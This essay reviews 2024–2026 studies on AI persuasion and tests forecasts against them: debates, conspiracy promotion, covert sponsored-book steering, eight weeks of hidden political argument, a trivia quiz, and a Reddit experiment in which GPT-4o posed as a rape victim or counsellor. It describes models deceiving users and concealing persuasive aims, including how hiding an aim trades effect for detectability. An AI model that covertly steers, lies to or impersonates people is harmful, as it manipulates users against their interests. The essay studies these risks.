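AI has passed the threshold for text conversations about policy, since it beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026. Linch's review of earlier work suggests that this happened quickly. Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as people in a 2024 study, and a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Some of the models tested against the experts in 2026 had been public since 2025, so AI may have had this ability months before the experiments showed it.

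This result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because listeners lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy. But it weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI couldn't have shifted opinions over 50% further than elite debaters did. However, the AI had no lead over coached debaters when it wrote at their speed and length, and Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for an advantage of roughly that kind.

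Their prediction about AI forecasting looks worse. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. That may not yet count as meaningfully outperforming a trained team with simple software, but it is much closer than the essay led readers to expect. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to the essay, had expected both predictions to prove false.

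AI can also mislead people in open conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. On average, the model was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it.

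Some results were more encouraging. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. The experiments show that a model can deceive people about conspiracies, but not that it does so better than a person, because they compared AI with AI.

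### Choosing a book

A shopper who takes advice gives up at least the chance to choose something else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to pick a Kindle book to receive after the experiment. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

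Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. The table shows the average score.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
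| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books near the top of a search page barely raised how often people chose them above the 20% expected from random choice. Showing them first in a chat had little more effect. The large increase came from what the chatbot said about them. Labels and a warning reduced that increase by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

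The chatbot had much less influence when it hid its aim. Compared with a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, the one that persuaded openly gained 34 points and the one that hid its aim gained 14, about 40% as much. A shop that wants to avoid notice therefore has to give up some sales but keeps a substantial share of them.

It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% kept it in each condition, with no significant differences. People the chatbot had steered seemed to value their choice about as much as the others did. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion conditions, from around 35%. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their mind.

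The low stakes limit how far this result generalizes. Most people preferred a dollar to the book, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred two dollars. Someone who hardly cares which book they get has little reason to resist a recommendation, and may resist much harder when choosing a mortgage. The experiment also had no human bookseller for comparison, so 61% is evidence of strong commercial persuasion but not of superhuman persuasion.

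### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that wanted to use a chatbot to change its users' politics would usually have to wait for them to raise a suitable topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works by building a chatbot and paying 3,160 American voters to use it. Users came to the chatbot wanting to talk about books.

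Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The researchers chose this policy because few people hold firm views on it and it comes up easily in talk about jobs or money. At the end, another group, which had used the ordinary chatbot, had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

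Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The covert argument changed the share of people who support the payment by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21. The open conversation's average effect on the five-point answer scale was 0.49 points, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the AI's effect in the policy experiments against human experts.

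Most of the gap comes from how little the covert chatbot said. On a combined measure of three questions, the effects in standard deviations were:

One open conversation: 0.36

Covert argument, among people it reached: 0.068

Covert argument, averaged over the whole group: 0.034

The covert argument failed to reach some people, which halved its effect. Even among those it reached, it was only about a fifth as strong as the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

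Reaching people was also difficult. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers added an economics news story and some suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4% of conversations. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give it more openings to raise the topic heard the argument more often, but they were no more persuaded.

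In a separate experiment where people had to discuss basic income, the same two models changed participants' opinions substantially. So the covert chatbot failed because of its situation and instructions, and more social data in training would probably have helped it very little.

Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, though they used it just as much during the study. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but more users would then notice the bias. It could also make the chatbot more persuasive without arguing harder, for instance by training the model to persuade or by drawing on biased sources, neither of which Velez and colleagues tried.

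It is much easier to hide that a persuader is a machine than to hide that it is trying to persuade. Linch describes an unauthorised experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted replies by GPT-4o, which sometimes posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The AI's accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users. These readers had asked for arguments and were already paying attention, so deceiving them about who was writing wasn't necessary to get them to listen.

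Election campaigns also struggle to get people's attention. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from 1.7% of them, or 170 out of every 10,000. Even if the chatbots swayed those 170 people as much as the open conversation swayed opinion on basic income, the campaign would gain about 36 votes, and people are usually harder to sway on candidates than on obscure policies.

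Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things could have caused the polling error. The low response rate does more to explain why such strong experimental results have had so little visible effect.

### Acting against one's own interest

The closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a study of 1,242 Americans. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, cited it in his newsletter *Import AI 414* in May 2025 as grounds for announcing that "superpersuasion is here." Participants took a quiz on trivia and the near future, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Some of them chatted by text with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders earned bonuses for succeeding.

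Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering quiz takers toward both right and wrong answers. Those it misled lost money by believing it, so this is a real but very small case of AI persuading people against their interest. However, the human persuaders were ordinary participants with no special training. Quiz takers also became harder for Claude to persuade as the quiz went on, perhaps because they learned to recognise its style, whereas a swindler usually needs trust to grow.

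Misleading someone about what is good for them is also different from getting them to do something they know is bad for them. The quiz tested only the first, which is also how most fraud works. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say which they mean. If misleading people counts, their prediction is more likely to be wrong, because the experiments on conspiracies and trivia show that AI can make false claims convincing.

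Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could empty someone's savings account, so the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. The table shows how the two forecasts score as of the end of 2026.

| Threshold | Best evidence so far | Altman: superhuman persuasion | Narayanan and Kapoor: no better than trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions on policy in open text conversations | AI beats experts | Correct | No prediction |
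| Steering purchases | 61% chose a sponsored book, but no human seller took part | Undecided | No prediction, unless the purchase harms the buyer |
| Covert political influence | About 1 point after eight weeks | Not shown | No prediction |
| Action against one's own interest | AI beats untrained people in a quiz with small stakes | Not shown | Not refuted |

Altman's claim about order is also only partly right so far. AI outperformed experts at one kind of persuasion before it could outperform people at everything. But it matched the best human forecasters within months of that result, so persuasion doesn't seem to have been far ahead of other difficult skills. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated general progress. If that progress continues,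 the gap Altman described as "well before" could turn out to be a year or two.

### Would children have been a good guide?

One way to forecast AI persuasion from how children learn is to assume that a model needs as many words as a child. Children start to challenge an opponent's evidence at about 11 or 12, after hearing around 54 million words. Google trained the original BERT on about 3.3 billion words in 2018, roughly 60 times as many. On this assumption, a model should have been able to argue like a twelve-year-old by then at the latest.

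BERT, released in 2018, could not manipulate people. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, but before instruction training it did only modestly better than chance on stories about false beliefs. The study in which a model roughly matched human persuaders came out in 2024. A forecast based on how many words children learn from would therefore have been at least six years too early, because models learn much less than children from each word.

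A more careful forecaster might have assumed that models need some fixed multiple of a child's words. The multiple could come from the false belief stories, where GPT-3 reached 74.5% with about 9,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and OLMo 2 13B reached the same score with about 170,000 times as many. Applying each to the twelve-year-old gives:

54 million × 9,000 ≈ 490 billion words

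54 million × 170,000 ≈ 9.2 trillion words

DeepMind's Chinchilla passed the lower figure in 2022, with about a trillion words of training text, and Meta's Llama 3.1 passed the higher one in 2024, with about 11 trillion. The second date matches that of the study in which AI performed as well as people, but nobody could have made this forecast in time, because researchers didn't publish OLMo 2's results on the stories until 2026.

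The match is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two multiples differ by a factor of 19, but the predicted dates are only two years apart because the amount of text in the largest known training sets nearly tripled each year between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. Almost any multiple in this range would therefore give a date in the early or middle 2020s.

A better test compares models trained on equal amounts of text. Meta trained the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, so under a fixed multiple they should be equally persuasive. The larger one has 50 times as many parameters and took about 50 times as much computation to train. The trend in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments implies that it should be about three points more persuasive.

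The remaining approach uses the order in which children acquire skills rather than the number of words they hear. Children typically pass false belief tasks at about four and later learn to fit arguments to a listener's beliefs. A forecaster might therefore have expected AI to need a good theory of mind before it could persuade people well.

Simple belief tracking was a reasonably good early sign of persuasive ability. Models could partly do it by 2022, two years before they matched people at persuasion. Planning theory of mind failed as an early sign, because models could persuade people before they mastered it. In 2025, o3 won only 6% of the games in which it had to find out what a program believed, but it was at least as good as human persuaders at changing real people's choices.

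Most children deceive people long before they pass a false belief task, so even in humans, understanding other minds doesn't reliably come before deception. A forecaster who had looked at early deception might have guessed that machines, too, could deceive people without understanding much about them.

### What would have forecast better

Growth in pretraining computation would have predicted steady improvement but not such a fast one. Ten times as much computation added 1.59 points in the 2025 experiments, and the AI systems of 2026 beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points. If models were level with ordinary people in 2024, computation alone would have had to grow by a factor of:

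10^(8.2/1.59) ≈ 140,000

Nothing close to that happened in two years. The comparison is rough because the 2024 study tested written arguments, while the later ones tested live conversations, which suit AI better. Still, something other than larger training runs must explain much of the gain.

Post-training is a good candidate for what makes some models more persuasive than others. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive in seven months, more than twice what ten times the computation would have added. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Nobody could have predicted that ranking from the amount of training text, because the companies don't publish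 how much they use.

But post-training is a poor basis for a long-range forecast, because outsiders can learn its effects only by testing the finished model. General ability would have been the most useful guide. The AI's advantage over experts came mainly from knowing a great deal and writing it down quickly, and chatbots could already do both by 2023. Beth Barnes had guessed in 2021 that models would find persuasion easier than long chains of careful argument. Someone who accepted that guess and expected rapid general progress would have predicted strong persuasion in text by the mid-2020s, without counting how many words a child hears.

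The same forecaster would have overestimated covert influence, however, by relying on general ability. The models that failed to shift opinions over eight weeks were far more capable than those that matched people at persuasion in 2024. To forecast their influence, the forecaster would have needed to estimate how often users would give them a chance to persuade and how much they could say without making the attempt obvious.

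### Abilities that AI has yet to show

The comparison with children can still be applied to practice, which matters most for exploiting someone over months. By the age of six, a child has made roughly 50,000 to 180,000 attempts to influence people. If models needed 9,000 to 170,000 times as many attempts, as they did with words, the range would be:

50,000 × 9,000 = 450 million attempts

180,000 × 170,000 ≈ 31 billion attempts

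A company whose 500 million weekly users each had one relevant conversation a week would collect the smaller number in about a week and the larger in about 14 months. So even this pessimistic assumption doesn't imply a long delay for a large company that chose to train on the results. A small fraud ring would take far longer to collect as much.

These figures are probably too high, since 56,283 conversations were enough to improve an open model noticeably. They also rest on the mistaken assumption that a week's conversations can teach a system what happens over six months. A system can't learn whether a lonely person's trust survives the first request for money until it has made that request. More users would let it observe more relationships at once, but wouldn't make any of them develop faster.

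Covert political influence depends more on how people use chatbots than on how much practice a model has had at persuasion. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If people start asking chatbots which way to vote, a company will have far more chances to influence them, even with a model no better at persuasion than today's.
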